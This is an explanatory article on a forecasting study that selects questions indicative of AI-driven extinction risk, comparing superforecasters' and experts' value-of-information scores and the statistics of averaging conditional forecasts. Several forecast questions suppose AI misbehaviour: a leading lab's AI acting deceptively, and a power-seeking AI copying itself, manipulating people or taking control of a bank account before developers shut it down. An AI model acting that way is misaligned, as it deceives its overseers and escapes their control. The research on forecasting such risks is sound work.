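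Small differences in wording can matter just as much. Dai and colleagues give an example from October 2025, when people were betting on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. When police arrested two suspects, the market's forecast rose from about 24% to 43%, a movement of 0.135 bits. A question about whether police would arrest a suspect captured that movement. A nearly identical question also required the suspect to be charged, which happened four days later. By then bettors had already reacted to the arrests, and the forecast moved by only 0.002 bits.

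Precise wording can also put forecasters off. The institute later posted CX30 on public forecasting sites. On Metaculus, *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* drew only 16 forecasters, with a combined forecast of 7.9%, while popular AI questions there had drawn hundreds. McCaslin and colleagues suspected that long, technical questions are less fun to answer.

### Filtering 75 questions down to 13

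A careful answer to one question took about 20 minutes, so answering all 75 would have taken each person 25 hours. The researchers instead asked eight superforecasters to spend about a minute on each question, giving snap judgements of the chance of a yes and their forecast of U if the answer was yes. Five teammates and collaborators who knew the worried experts' views stood in for those experts. They ranked their ten favourite questions in each of three periods and gave quick forecasts only for those.

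Some questions were not ready for this. One, about whether experts would consider an extinction-level virus possible and affordable, still had blanks for how contagious and deadly the virus had to be. The stand-ins were also poor predictors of what the experts found informative.

The researchers wanted some questions that mattered to each group, some that might reduce the disagreement between the groups, and a few for comparison, so they did not simply keep the 13 with the highest scores.

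| Question | Latest date | Why the researchers kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will be feasible and cheap (CQ30) | 2030 | Superforecasters' highest score |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years (VL30) | 2030 | Stand-ins' first choice |
| AI arms race with no dominant actor (NG30) | 2030 | Stand-ins' second choice |
| AI keeps many people from voting, travelling or using their money (CX30) | 2030 | Most likely to narrow disagreement |
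| A leading laboratory's AI behaves deceptively (ZD30) | 2030 | Fairly high scores from both groups |
| AI buys goods and services by itself (EX30) | 2030 | Random choice from the bottom half |
| AI passes a Turing test set for a public bet (STQ9) | 2030 | Most popular on Metaculus |
| Developers shut down a costly AI that seeks power (ZA50) | 2050 | Superforecasters' highest score |
| AI does executives' jobs, or research productivity soars (EX50) | 2050 | Stand-ins' first choice |
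| AI spending is high, alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention (VL70) | 2070 | Stand-ins' second choice |
| No aligned AGI exists (CX70) | 2070 | Most likely to narrow disagreement |
| Charity, honest government or democracy declines sharply (HS50) | 2050 | Random choice from the bottom half |
| AI matches graduate students in a two-hour test (STQ247) | 2040 | Most popular on Metaculus |

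Eleven of the 13 questions came from the interviews. The other two came from Metaculus and gave a first comparison with questions that forecasters already used. The two randomly chosen questions checked the filter, because strong results for them in the main survey would suggest that it was discarding good questions.

In the main survey, the researchers asked the eight superforecasters to spend about 20 minutes on each question, more than four hours in total. Eleven experts had less time, so each answered three or six randomly chosen questions. The researchers later gave the superforecasters two more interview questions that the filter had removed. One of these, CX50, scored well enough to become one of the four questions in the final tree.

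### Why separate ratings cannot make a tree

The main survey produced a probability for each question and a forecast of U if the answer was yes. A tree with two or more questions also requires the probability that the events happen together and a forecast of U if they do, neither of which can be worked out from the separate ratings.

Suppose a forecaster considers two possible events, A and B, and fills in a table of all four scenarios:

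| Scenario | Chance of scenario | Chance of U in that scenario | Contribution to P(U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 63% | 0.5% | 0.315% |
| A only | 17% | 1% | 0.170% |
| B only | 12% | 2% | 0.240% |
| Both A and B | 8% | 10% | 0.800% |

The separate ratings are easy to recover from this table. The contributions add up to P(U) = 1.525%. A happens in two of the scenarios, with a total chance of 25%, and B in two with a total chance of 20%. Dividing the relevant contributions by these chances gives the conditional forecasts:

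P(U|A) = (0.170% + 0.800%) ÷ 25% = 3.88%

P(U|B) = (0.240% + 0.800%) ÷ 20% = 5.2%

The forecast for A and B both happening can't be calculated from the separate forecasts for A and B. The forecaster gives 10% if both happen, but multiplying the relative risks gives about 13%. A multiplies the forecast by 3.88 ÷ 1.525 = 2.54, and B multiplies it by 5.2 ÷ 1.525 = 3.41, so together they would multiply it by 8.68.

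In this case 13% is impossible. Out of 100,000 futures, A and B both happen in 8,000, and 13.2% of those would be about 1,060 extinctions. But the forecaster expects only 970 extinctions in all the futures where A happens, with or without B.

The shortcut would be correct if A and B were unrelated, both across all futures and among the futures that end in U. If they were unrelated overall, they would happen together in 25% × 20% = 5% of futures. The forecaster expects 8%, or 1.6 times as many. Learning that A has happened raises the chance of B from 20% to 32%, so the forecast of 3.88% already includes some of the danger from B, and multiplying counts that part twice. Among the futures that end in U, A and B occur together 1.21 times as often as they would if unrelated, which partly offsets the double counting. Multiplying 13.2% by 1.21 and dividing by 1.6 gives the correct 10%.

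Forecasters can give the same separate ratings and still have different trees. Suppose the contributions in the last column stay the same, but a second forecaster puts the chance of both A and B happening at 12%. The separate chances of A and B are still 25% and 20%, so "A only" falls to 13% and "B only" to 8%. The forecast of U if both happen is then 0.8 ÷ 12, or 6.7%. For a third forecaster who puts the chance of both at 5%, it is 16%. All three agree on P(U), P(A), P(B), P(U|A) and P(U|B), but their trees can differ because those are only five numbers and a tree with two questions needs seven.

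### How much two answers reveal together

VOI has the same problem, because the score for two questions together need not equal the sum of their separate scores. In the example, A has a VOI of 0.0074 bits and B has 0.0122 bits, a total of 0.0196. The forecaster's uncertainty about U is 0.1139 bits at the start and would average 0.0968 bits once the forecaster learned both answers, so the two answers together have a VOI of only 0.0170 bits, or 15% of the maximum.

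The chain rule for mutual information gives the correct total:

VOI(A and B together) = VOI(A) + VOI(B once A is known)

To find the last term, calculate B's score separately for each answer to A. If A has happened, the forecast is 3.88%, B has a 32% chance, and learning about B is worth 0.0317 bits. If A has not happened, the forecast is 0.74%, B has a 16% chance, and learning about B is worth only 0.0022 bits. Weighting these by the chances of A happening or not gives

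VOI(B once A is known) = 0.25 × 0.0317 + 0.75 × 0.0022 = 0.0096 bits

Adding the 0.0074 bits from A gives 0.0170 again. If the forecaster learns B first, B is worth 0.0122 bits and A then adds 0.0048, which gives the same total. With more questions, the total is the sum of each question's score given the answers to all the questions before it.

The separate scores add up to more than the total here because some of the information is redundant, meaning that either answer would provide it. Two newspapers that print the same agency report are almost entirely redundant. The opposite is synergy, where two answers together provide information that neither provides alone. If U is whether two fair coins land the same way up, seeing one coin gives no information about U, but seeing both determines it.

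A pair of questions can have both properties at once. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, pointed out that interaction information, the usual measure for three variables, combines the two and can be negative. They proposed measuring redundancy separately. For each possible outcome of U, they calculate the average information the forecaster gets from each question about that outcome, take the smaller amount, and then average over the outcomes.

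In the example, when U happens, learning about A gives a forecaster an average of 0.48 bits about U, and learning about B gives 0.78 bits. When U does not happen, both amounts are tiny, but A's is still smaller. By this definition, all of A's 0.0074 bits are therefore redundant with B. Yet A still adds 0.0048 bits of synergy once B is known. For example, if B has happened, the forecast is 5.2%, and learning about A moves it to either 2% or 10%. Adding the separate scores for A and B overstates the total by 0.0026 bits, the redundancy minus the synergy. Other definitions of redundancy can divide the information differently, but the total from the chain rule stays the same.

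This affects which questions belong in a tree. Picking the questions with the highest individual scores may produce several versions of the same warning. It would be better to choose the best question first, then the one that adds most to it, even if that second question scores low on its own.

A question writer can also combine two conditions into one question. Of the 25 interview questions about alignment, ten joined different themes, eight of them with "and". McCaslin and colleagues thought it likely that most of the very best questions are combinations of this kind. In the example, a question that resolves yes only if both A and B happen is worth 0.0153 bits, more than either alone and nearly as much as learning both answers separately. A question that resolves yes if either happens is worth only 0.0084 bits, less than B alone. The "and" question is worth more because it isolates the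 one high-risk scenario. With other numbers it could be worth less, particularly if A and B almost never happened together. Question writers therefore faced a trade-off when they removed conditions to make questions more likely to resolve yes.

### The sixteen-scenario survey

To build a real tree, the researchers had to ask about combinations directly. They chose four questions that the superforecasters had rated among the most informative: AI stopping people from voting or using their money (CX30), extinction-level pathogens (CQ30), AI causing a million deaths (CX50), and the shutdown of a power-seeking AI (ZA50). Four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible combinations of answers. The researchers considered the task too demanding for the busy experts, so they gave it only to the superforecasters, and seven of the eight responded. The experts' diagram shows three questions side by side, with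 no forecasts for combinations.

Each superforecaster received a spreadsheet that showed their earlier forecasts for the four questions. For each of the 16 scenarios, they entered its probability and their forecast of U if it occurred. The probabilities had to add up to 100%, since exactly one scenario will happen. The spreadsheet also showed the overall risk that their answers implied, and they could then revise their forecasts for the individual questions.

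The group's combined answers implied a 0.94% risk of extinction. The risk would be about 10% (10.7 times as high) if all four questions resolved yes, and about 0.3% (0.3 times as high) if all four resolved no.

For a simpler diagram, the researchers sorted the 16 scenarios by only the answers to the questions on pathogens and AI-caused deaths. The group gave a 2.82% chance that both questions would resolve yes, in which case the risk would rise from 0.94% to 6.21%. Multiplying 2.82% by 6.21% gives 0.175%, so this case accounts for nearly a fifth of the total risk. If both resolved no, the risk would fall by about half.

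The separate survey ratings could not simply be multiplied to produce this tree. In the main survey, the average relative risks for the four questions were about 13, 1.9, 23 and 2.4, though a few extreme answers inflated these averages. Multiplied together, they would make extinction about 1,400 times as likely, raising even the main survey's average risk of 0.25% to an impossible probability of about 350%. When superforecasters considered all four events together, they arrived at a factor of 10.7.

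The group's overall forecast also rose between the main survey in July 2023 and the scenario survey, which took place mainly in February and March 2024, with a follow-up in May. One respondent went from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%, while the other five did not change their forecasts. These two changes raised the average by half a percentage point, and some of the remaining increase came from how the researchers averaged the scenario answers. The two respondents may have been reacting to events, or working through the scenarios may have changed their minds. If the scenarios did, building a tree alters the forecasts it is supposed to describe. The survey cannot separate these explanations because no comparison group updated its forecasts without filling in the scenarios.

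A tree this detailed quickly becomes impractical because each added question splits every existing scenario in two. A full tree requires a forecast of U for every scenario and a probability for all but one, since the probabilities must add up to 100%. Separate ratings require only two numbers for each question, plus P(U).

| Questions | Scenarios | Numbers for a full tree | Numbers for separate ratings |
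|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 16 | 31 | 9 |
| 5 | 32 | 63 | 11 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 16,383 | 27 |

A full tree of the 13 questions in the main survey would therefore require more than 16,000 judgements from each person. Forecasters could reduce the number by assuming that some questions have no bearing on others, as the designers of larger Bayesian networks do, but they would have to justify each assumption.

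The judgements also become harder as the scenarios multiply, because each scenario becomes less likely. Four of the 16 scenarios involved both feasible pathogens and a million deaths from AI. Their combined chance was 2.82%, an average of 0.7% each. For each one, the superforecasters had to estimate the chance of extinction in a world they thought would almost certainly never exist.

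## Which questions scored highest, and how stable the scores were

In the main survey by McCaslin and colleagues, the eight superforecasters rated all 13 questions that passed the filter. Each of the 11 experts saw only a few questions, chosen at random, so no question received more than six expert answers. The average starting P(U) was 0.25% among superforecasters and 16.8% among experts.

Every superforecaster gave U a chance below 1%, and all but one of the experts gave it at least 5%. The superforecasters had already debated AI risk with a worried group in a long FRI project, so they knew the arguments for concern but still did not share it. The experts came from the list of candidates for the same project. Because the groups also differed in training and forecasting experience, a gap between their scores could come from any of these differences.

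The table gives each group's average percent of maximum VOI for the leading questions. The researchers added CX50 in a later survey, which seven superforecasters and no experts answered.

| Question | Latest date | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills a million people and the response is weak (CX50) | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI keeps many people from voting, travelling or using their money (CX30) | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
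| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years (VL30) | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI that seeks power (ZA50) | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will be feasible and cheap (CQ30) | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI spending is high, alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention (VL70) | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI exists (CX70) | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

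Even the highest scores were modest. On average, the superforecasters expected the answer to their top question to remove about 6% of their uncertainty about U, and the experts expected the answer to theirs to remove about 15%.

### What the two groups found informative

The superforecasters' two highest-scoring questions were about harm that AI would already have done. ZA50 is about an AI that developers catch in time. It resolves yes if, by 2050, developers try to disable or destroy an AI system because it showed any of seven kinds of behaviour, such as taking control of a bank account, copying itself, manipulating people or interfering with weapons. The system must have cost at least $5 million to develop. The superforecasters gave this a 38% chance on average and the experts 54%.

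The two questions that scored highest with the experts are about the state of the world in 2070. VL70 resolves yes if two conditions are met within three years of total spending on computing for machine learning reaching $1 trillion. Most of a panel must strongly agree that alignment looks difficult and that most commercially useful systems would be dangerous, and the US Congress must mention AI safety much less often than it mentioned COVID-19 in 2021. CX70 resolves yes if, by 2070, no system has both passed demanding tests of knowledge and programming and convinced leading safety researchers that it is aligned.

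The groups disagreed about both the direction and the size of CX70's effect. A yes would multiply the experts' forecasts of extinction by 1.5 on average, but the superforecasters' by 0.8. Aligned AGI may not exist because people have built AGI that nobody can trust, or because they haven't built AGI at all. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters had the second possibility in mind, which would make 2070 look safer. The VOI score doesn't show this kind of disagreement, because it counts a fall in the forecast as well as a rise.

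The pathogen question also ranked very differently in the two groups. It came fourth of the 13 with the superforecasters and twelfth with the experts. A yes would slightly lower the experts' forecasts of extinction on average. Another question, a popular one from Metaculus, was about whether a machine will outscore at least two of three graduate students in a two-hour exam before 2040. It came third with the experts and twelfth with the superforecasters.

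McCaslin and colleagues read these results as weak evidence that both groups learn from concrete harms, while only the experts learn much from questions about alignment. The pattern has exceptions. ZA50 did well with the superforecasters although it could resolve yes without anyone being harmed, and the pathogen question is about what would be possible, not anything that has happened.

There is firmer evidence that the experts found distant questions more informative. Their scores averaged 5.9% for questions resolving after 2030 and 0.63% for those resolving by then. The difference was statistically significant (p = .043) and did not depend on any single question or respondent. The superforecasters' averages for the interview questions were close, at 1.5% and 1.2%. Later events tend to have higher mutual information with U, so the experts' higher scores for later questions do not mean that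 those questions would make better warnings.

### The comparison with popular questions

Interviewing 24 people and writing 75 questions would be a lot of wasted work if forecasting sites already had questions that were just as good. To check, McCaslin and colleagues collected 265 AI questions from public sites, nearly all from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold. They picked ten that had drawn many participants, while also aiming for some variety of topic and limiting the number of questions by famous authors. The superforecasters rated these ten in the same way as the interview questions.

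The most informative of the ten questions, with a score of 0.28%, was whether OpenAI would announce by June 2027 that it had solved the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI. Two others, on whether a language model would beat a top chess grandmaster and whether AI could make a good full-length film on request, scored 0.00%.

The comparison included 13 interview questions. Eleven had passed the filter, and the researchers brought back two that it had dropped, CX50 and HB30. HB30 is about governments putting AI in control of nuclear weapons. Nine of the 13 scored higher than every platform question.

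| | Interview questions | Platform questions | Reported difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolve by 2030 | 1.22% | 0.12% | Nine times more informative (p = .025) |
| Resolve later | 1.56% | 0.13% | Eleven times more informative (p = .10) |

"Nine times more" here means ten times as much. The first p-value means that if the two kinds of question were equally informative, a gap at least this large would appear by chance 2.5% of the time. The second gap is bigger but not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers corrected for multiple comparisons when comparing individual questions, but not here. Correcting for these two comparisons would have doubled the first p-value to .05.

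A more serious problem is that the selection process favored the interview questions. Nine of the 13 had been screened for high scores or for the power to narrow disagreement, using data that came largely from the same superforecasters. The two that the researchers brought back had also scored well in that data. CX50 had the highest average of the later questions, and HB30 had the second-highest of those for 2030. The researchers chose the platform questions for their popularity, without screening them in this way.

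The researchers drew two questions at random from the bottom half of the interview set. EX30, on AI buying goods and services by itself, scored 0.02%, and HS50, on the decline of charity, honest government or democracy, scored 0.26%. They average 0.14%, while the ten platform questions average 0.12%. Two questions from the bottom half cannot represent all 75, but they show that a question from an expert interview can be no more informative than a popular platform question.

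McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that the result is unsurprising, since forecasting sites mostly look for questions that people want to answer, not ones that reveal something about a more distant event. They argue that it still matters to people who use forecasts for planning, because it suggests that deliberately searching for informative questions is worth the effort. This is a reasonable defence of the interviews and filter together, but it does not show that the interviews were necessary. The researchers did not run all 265 platform questions through the same filter and compare the winners, so nobody knows how much of the gap would have remained. They describe the comparison mainly as a demonstration and expect that a larger study would produce quite different numbers.

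The comparison also reflects only the superforecasters' views. The experts rated just two platform questions. One of them, the exam question, scored 4.19%, higher than nine of the 11 interview questions they rated. The experts' scores averaged 3.0% for the interview questions and 2.2% for the two platform questions. There are too few answers to draw a firm conclusion, but these averages don't suggest a tenfold advantage for the interview questions.

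The interviews turned up subjects that the platforms had neglected. Counted by topic labels, questions about alignment made up 20% of the interview set and 12% of the platform set, while questions about harm from AI made up 20% and 7%. One researcher judged that existing platform questions fully or mostly covered only two of 31 alignment ideas from the interviews, but that researcher had conducted many of the interviews. Whether a question is new also doesn't determine how informative it is.

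A much smaller contest compared different sources of questions more fairly, because the same raters scored all the questions and nobody filtered them first. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes a session at a 2023 forecasting conference where half the room wrote questions that might bear on the share of married couples worldwide who will be same-sex in 2050. The other half rated the questions by making conditional forecasts. The organisers mixed in questions from GPT-3.5, a language model they had trained further for the task, and the raters did not know which questions were the model's. On average, the model's questions scored higher, but the contest was too small to prove much.

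### How much depends on one person

CX30 ranks first on the superforecasters' list for 2030 because of one respondent, whose score of 25% came from giving the event a very small chance and a very large effect. Three of the other seven said the event would not change their forecast of extinction, and a fourth said it would lower it. Without that score, CX30's average falls from 3.55% to about 0.5%, and it drops from first to fifth among the seven interview questions for 2030. The average for the 2030 interview questions also falls, from ten times the platform questions' average to about six and a half times.

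The highest score, for CX50, also depends on a single strong opinion. Without CX50, the average for the later interview questions would fall from 1.56% to 0.60%, still between four and five times the platform average.

The researchers knew this and chose the arithmetic mean anyway. They argued that in such a small group, an apparent outlier may represent a real faction in a larger population. If one forecaster in eight sees CX30 as a critical warning, an average that ignored that person would lose important information. But eight people are too few to tell whether an outlier represents a faction, one person's unusual view, or an answer that person wouldn't have given on another day.

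CX50's rank depended heavily on whether the researchers used the median or the mean. They filtered questions by the superforecasters' median VOI, which one extreme answer can hardly move. By that measure, CX50 missed the cut and would have been left out of the main survey. In the final results they used the mean, and CX50 came first. Both methods are defensible.

After correction for multiple comparisons, no two questions differed significantly in either group. When researchers compare many pairs, some differences will look significant by luck, so McCaslin and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons, up to a maximum of 1. For the superforecasters, every corrected p-value was 1. The smallest among the experts was .638, for the gap between CX70, at 14.71%, and HS50, at 0.25%. The questions may still differ in how informative they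 are, but the survey was too small to prove that any particular one beats another.

### One-minute and twenty-minute answers

The superforecasters rated most of these questions twice, first quickly in the filter and then carefully in the main survey two months later. The table compares their average scores for the questions that resolve by 2030.

| Question | One minute | Twenty minutes |
|---|---|---|
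| AI keeps many people from voting, travelling or using their money (CX30) | 0.26% | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years (VL30) | 0% | 1.68% |
| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will be feasible and cheap (CQ30) | 7.84% | 1.37% |
| A leading laboratory's AI behaves deceptively (ZD30) | 1.32% | 0.98% |
| Governments put AI in control of nuclear weapons (HB30) | 1.66% | 0.68% |
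| AI arms race with no dominant actor (NG30) | 0.12% | 0.26% |
| AI buys goods and services by itself (EX30) | 0.0002% | 0.02% |

The order changed almost completely, apart from the two questions at the bottom. Every respondent gave VL30 a score of zero in the quick round, and it then came second. Across all respondents and questions for 2030, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.31. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 means that one set doesn't help predict the other. The correlation was above 0.8 for only two people and near zero or slightly negative for five, and the researchers lacked quick answers from the eighth.

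The respondent who gave CX30 25% in the main survey had given it 1.8% in the quick round. The same person's score for the pathogen question fell from 43% in the quick round to 1.2% in the main survey. The 43% accounts for most of that question's quick-round average of 7.84%, so this one person's answers put a different question at the top of the ranking in each round.

The pathogen question had changed in between, from an unfinished draft to a version that asks what a panel of specialists believes could happen within 70 years. Such changes can matter a great deal. Dai and colleagues found that 24% of pairs of very similar machine-written questions resolved differently when both questions contained a numerical threshold. But the wording of CX30 did not change, so its rise must have another cause.

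The correlation for the later questions was 0.99, but one extreme score can produce a figure that high almost by itself. Suppose four answers score 0, 1, 0 and 1 in the first round and 1, 0, 0 and 1 in the second. Their correlation is zero. Adding a fifth answer that scores 40 both times raises the correlation to 0.999, although the first four are still uncorrelated. CX50 has the same effect here. It averaged 6.82% in the quick round and 6.34% in the main survey, both times because of a single outlier.

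Individual scores for the later questions correlated at only 0.1 to 0.4, except for the top two questions, CX50 and ZA50. Even so, the order of the later questions was steadier than the order for 2030. CX50 and ZA50 came first and second both times, and HS50 came last both times. Several people changed their ZA50 scores noticeably, but the changes were in different directions and largely cancelled out, so the average fell only slightly, from 1.71% to 1.59%.

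The probabilities behind the scores also changed. After more thought, the superforecasters raised their average probability for the 2030 events from about 24% to 31%, and for the later events from 19% to 28%. For the 2030 events, their first and second estimates of each event's probability correlated at 0.37, and their first and second forecasts of extinction if the event happened correlated at 0.2. The lower correlation is more worrying because a tree is supposed to record those conditional forecasts.

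These results are not a clean test of reliability, because respondents had 20 times as long for their second answers, two months of news had passed, and some questions had been reworded. The extra time may have made the second answers better. To learn how stable careful answers are, the researchers would have had to repeat the twenty-minute survey with the same questions.

The low correlation for 2030 also partly answers the objection to the platform comparison. If one-minute scores hardly predict twenty-minute scores, filtering by them cannot have given the surviving questions much of an advantage. The filter may still have helped by removing the worst questions, since the two lowest scorers were low both times. The researchers could measure the correlation only for questions that reached the main survey, so they could not check how well the quick round had identified weak questions among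 the rest. The objection is stronger for the later questions, because their quick scores better predicted which ones would rank highest.

### The stand-ins for the experts

The filter worked worse for the experts because the five colleagues who stood in for them often misjudged which questions the experts would find informative. For the 2030 questions, the stand-ins' ratings had a strong negative correlation with the experts' own scores, so the questions the stand-ins favoured tended to score lower.

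The stand-ins' first choice for 2030, on deep learning revenue, came fourth of seven in the experts' scores, and their second choice, on the arms race, came fifth. EX30, one of the two random checks, came second. The stand-ins did moderately well on the later questions, where their ranking had a correlation of about 0.4 with the experts' average scores. Their second choice, VL70, came second of six, but their first choice, on AI doing executives' jobs, came fifth.

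These correlations rest on six or seven questions with four to six expert answers each, so their exact size means little. But a question that the filter would have discarded beat five of the six others for 2030, and McCaslin and colleagues conclude that many of the questions the filter did discard might have done better than the average question that passed it, if the experts had seen them. CX30 is the experts' favourite among seven questions that mostly other people had picked for them, which means much less than being their favourite of the whole set.

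The stand-ins had talked with the experts at length and may have known well how worried the experts were and why. Predicting how far a particular event would move someone's forecast is a different skill, and the experts themselves may not have known until they worked it out. Anyone who wants to save money by replacing experts with well-informed colleagues, or with a language model that imitates the experts, would first need to test the substitute against the experts' own answers.

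### Two checks on the ranking

McCaslin and colleagues used two further calculations to check how much their rankings depended on particular people. The first converts each person's scores into z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a score lies above or below that person's average. Someone who gives three questions 1%, 2% and 3% gets z-scores of −1, 0 and 1, and so does someone who gives them 10%, 20% and 30%. Averaging z-scores stops people who give high scores to everything from dominating the result.

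Using z-scores also limits the effect of a single extreme answer. With 15 questions, even the most extreme answer is less than four standard deviations above that person's average, so one person out of eight can add less than half a point to a question's average z-score. But z-scores discard real differences in size. If a superforecaster thinks that none of the questions matters much, the one they rate highest still gets a high z-score. And when an expert rated only three questions, each question's z-score depends heavily on which other two the expert happened to see.

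The table shows how seven questions ranked by each measure, out of the 13 that both groups rated. CX50 is missing because the experts never saw it.

| Question | Superforecasters, average score | Superforecasters, z-score | Experts, average score | Experts, z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking AI shut down (ZA50) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| People kept from voting, travel or money (CX30) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
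| High spending, hard alignment, little attention (VL70) | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| No aligned AGI (CX70) | 7 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Feasible pathogens (CQ30) | 4 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| Machine matches graduate students | 12 | 13 | 3 | 5 |
| AI buys goods and services (EX30) | 13 | 12 | 7 | 7 |

VL70 shows why the second measure is useful. Its average score among the experts was high, at 10.19%, but its average z-score was slightly below zero, which suggests that one or two people with very high scores produced most of that average. The superforecasters gave it only 0.54%, but that was fairly high by their standards.

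The other check, called pairwise wins, uses a resampling simulation. A computer draws a new group at random from the real respondents, typically counting some people more than once and leaving others out, and recalculates every question's average. The researchers repeated this many times and counted how often each question beat the others in its period. If each simulated group has eight members, about a third of the groups will leave out the person behind CX30's high score, so a ranking that depends on that person will change from group to group.

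Among the superforecasters, ZA50 did best, winning 87% of its comparisons with other later questions. CX30 won 83% of its comparisons for 2030, and the pathogen question won 75%. CX50 won only 67%, although it had the highest average in the study. Among the experts, CX70 won 95%, CX30 won 87% and VL70 won 80%. ZA50 won only 47%, because the experts' other later questions included several with high averages. At the low end, HS50 won none of its comparisons among the experts, and EX30 won 3% among the superforecasters.

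Simulated groups can show whether a result depends on one of the eight superforecasters surveyed, but they add no new opinions. If all eight share a blind spot, every simulated group will too.

ZA50 did best on these checks. It is the only question in the top four on all four rankings, and the superforecasters' average score for it was almost the same after one minute as after twenty. CX30 is in the top five on all four, so it belongs on a shortlist for both groups, but removing one answer costs it first place with the superforecasters. CX70's high rank is well supported only for the experts. Both groups gave low scores to HS50 and the arms-race question, and the superforecasters found almost no value in several of the most popular platform questions. The order of the questions in between could easily change with another eight people.

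The Forecasting Research Institute has warned against reading much into any single number from so few experts, and it has tried to collect more forecasts. In August 2024, McCaslin and colleagues opened a Metaculus series where the public can forecast U and four of the most informative indicators. The series also includes four conditional pairs, in which people forecast U twice, once assuming the indicator resolves yes and once assuming it resolves no.

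## What goes wrong when conditional judgements are averaged

The rules of probability constrain how each person's P(c), P(U|c) and P(U) fit together. If a researcher averages each of the three across a group, the averages can contradict one another even when every member's probabilities are coherent. More forecasters would make the averages in these surveys steadier but would not remove this fault.

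### Two coherent people and an impossible average

Suppose Ana and Ben both put P(U) at 0.1%. Ana gives c a 0.5% chance and would raise her forecast to 10% if it happened. Ben gives c a 20% chance and would stay at 0.1%. Ana's answers are those of the superforecaster who gave CX30 its score of 25%. CX30 is the question about AI keeping people from voting or using their money.

Both are coherent. Ana gives "U and c" a probability of 0.5% × 10% = 0.05%, half of her P(U). Ben gives it 20% × 0.1% = 0.02%, a fifth of his P(U).

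Averaging their answers one column at a time gives a mean P(c) of 10.25%, a mean P(U|c) of 5.05% and a mean P(U) of 0.1%. Multiplying the first two gives "U and c" a probability of 0.52%, about five times the probability of U. This is impossible, because every future that contains both c and extinction is also a future that contains extinction. The formula for the forecast if c does not happen gives −0.47%, so nobody can calculate a VOI from these averages.

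The trouble is that an average of products is not usually the product of the averages. A coherent group forecast can start from the products instead. The mean probability of "U and c" is (0.05% + 0.02%) ÷ 2 = 0.035%, and dividing that by the mean P(c) gives

pooled P(U|c) = 0.035% ÷ 10.25% = 0.34%

This is an average of Ana's 10% and Ben's 0.1%, but Ben's figure gets 40 times the weight because he gave c 40 times the probability. A good argument for this weighting is that if c happens, Ben will have predicted it far better than Ana, so anyone who had trusted them equally should then trust Ben more. But only Ana regards c as a warning, and the pooled forecast barely reflects her view.

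Relative risks differ just as much. Ana's is 100 and Ben's is 1, so the mean is 50.5, but the pooled forecast rises only by a factor of 3.4. An event with a 10.25% chance can multiply a forecast by at most 9.8.

Averages will often err in this direction. A person with coherent judgements can have a very large relative risk only if their P(c) is very small, so the largest relative risks in a group come from people who think the event is unlikely. Averaging the columns combines those relative risks with other people's higher values of P(c).

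The 5.05% is the average a researcher would find if c happened, Ana and Ben updated as they said they would, and the researcher asked them again. If c did not happen, the new average would be 0.075%. Weighting these two averages by the mean chances of c happening or not gives 0.59%, nearly six times today's 0.1%. A group summarised this way would expect its own forecast to rise, which no coherent person can do.

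Medians can fail in the same way. Imagine three people:

| | P(c) | P(U given c) | P(U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 50% | 1% | 1% |
| Second person | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Third person | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| Median | 50% | 10% | 1% |

Each person is coherent, but the medians give "U and c" a probability of 5% and U a probability of 1%.

### Impossible averages in the published tables

McCaslin and colleagues report each group's average P(c) beside its average relative risk, and for two of the superforecasters' questions, the two averages can't both be true of a single forecast. For CX30, the average chance is 16% and the average relative risk is 13.4. An event with a 16% chance can multiply a forecast by at most 6.25, because "U and c" can't be more likely than U, but these averages make it about twice as likely.

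This result comes from one respondent, the one with Ana's answers, whose relative risk was 100. The other seven averaged about 1, so the mean is (100 + 7) ÷ 8 = 13.4. That respondent gave CX30 a 0.5% chance, which allows a multiplier of up to 200, but the other seven gave it an average chance of 18%.

For a rough idea of what a coherent pool would show, suppose that each of the other seven gave the event an 18% chance and would not have changed their forecast if it happened. The group's P(U) would then rise from 0.25% to 0.31% if the event happened, a multiplier of 1.2 rather than 13.4.

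CX50, the question about AI causing a million deaths, has an average relative risk of 23.2 and an average probability of 6%, but a 6% probability allows a relative risk of at most 16.7. The table's caption calls the 6% a geometric mean of odds. This may be a mistake, because the six interview questions in that column average 28%, which the researchers report elsewhere as the ordinary mean for those questions. The 23.2 and the 6% conflict whichever mean was used.

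None of this affects the VOI scores, because the researchers calculated each person's score from that person's own answers before averaging. But anyone who tries to build a tree or calculate a score from the two columns in the table will have this problem.

### The experts' diagram

The diagram of the experts' views combines averages from different sets of people. For each question, the researchers took the average relative risk among the four to six experts who answered it and multiplied it by 17%, the average P(U) of all 11 experts.

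Applying a multiplier from someone with a low forecast to a high forecast can give an unreasonable result. Suppose two experts both give c a 10% chance. If c happened, one would raise P(U) from 1% to 8%, a relative risk of 8, and the other would keep it at 33%, a relative risk of 1. Their average P(U) is 17% and their average relative risk is 4.5. The diagram's method multiplies these averages and puts the risk after c at 76.5%, although neither expert would go above 33%.

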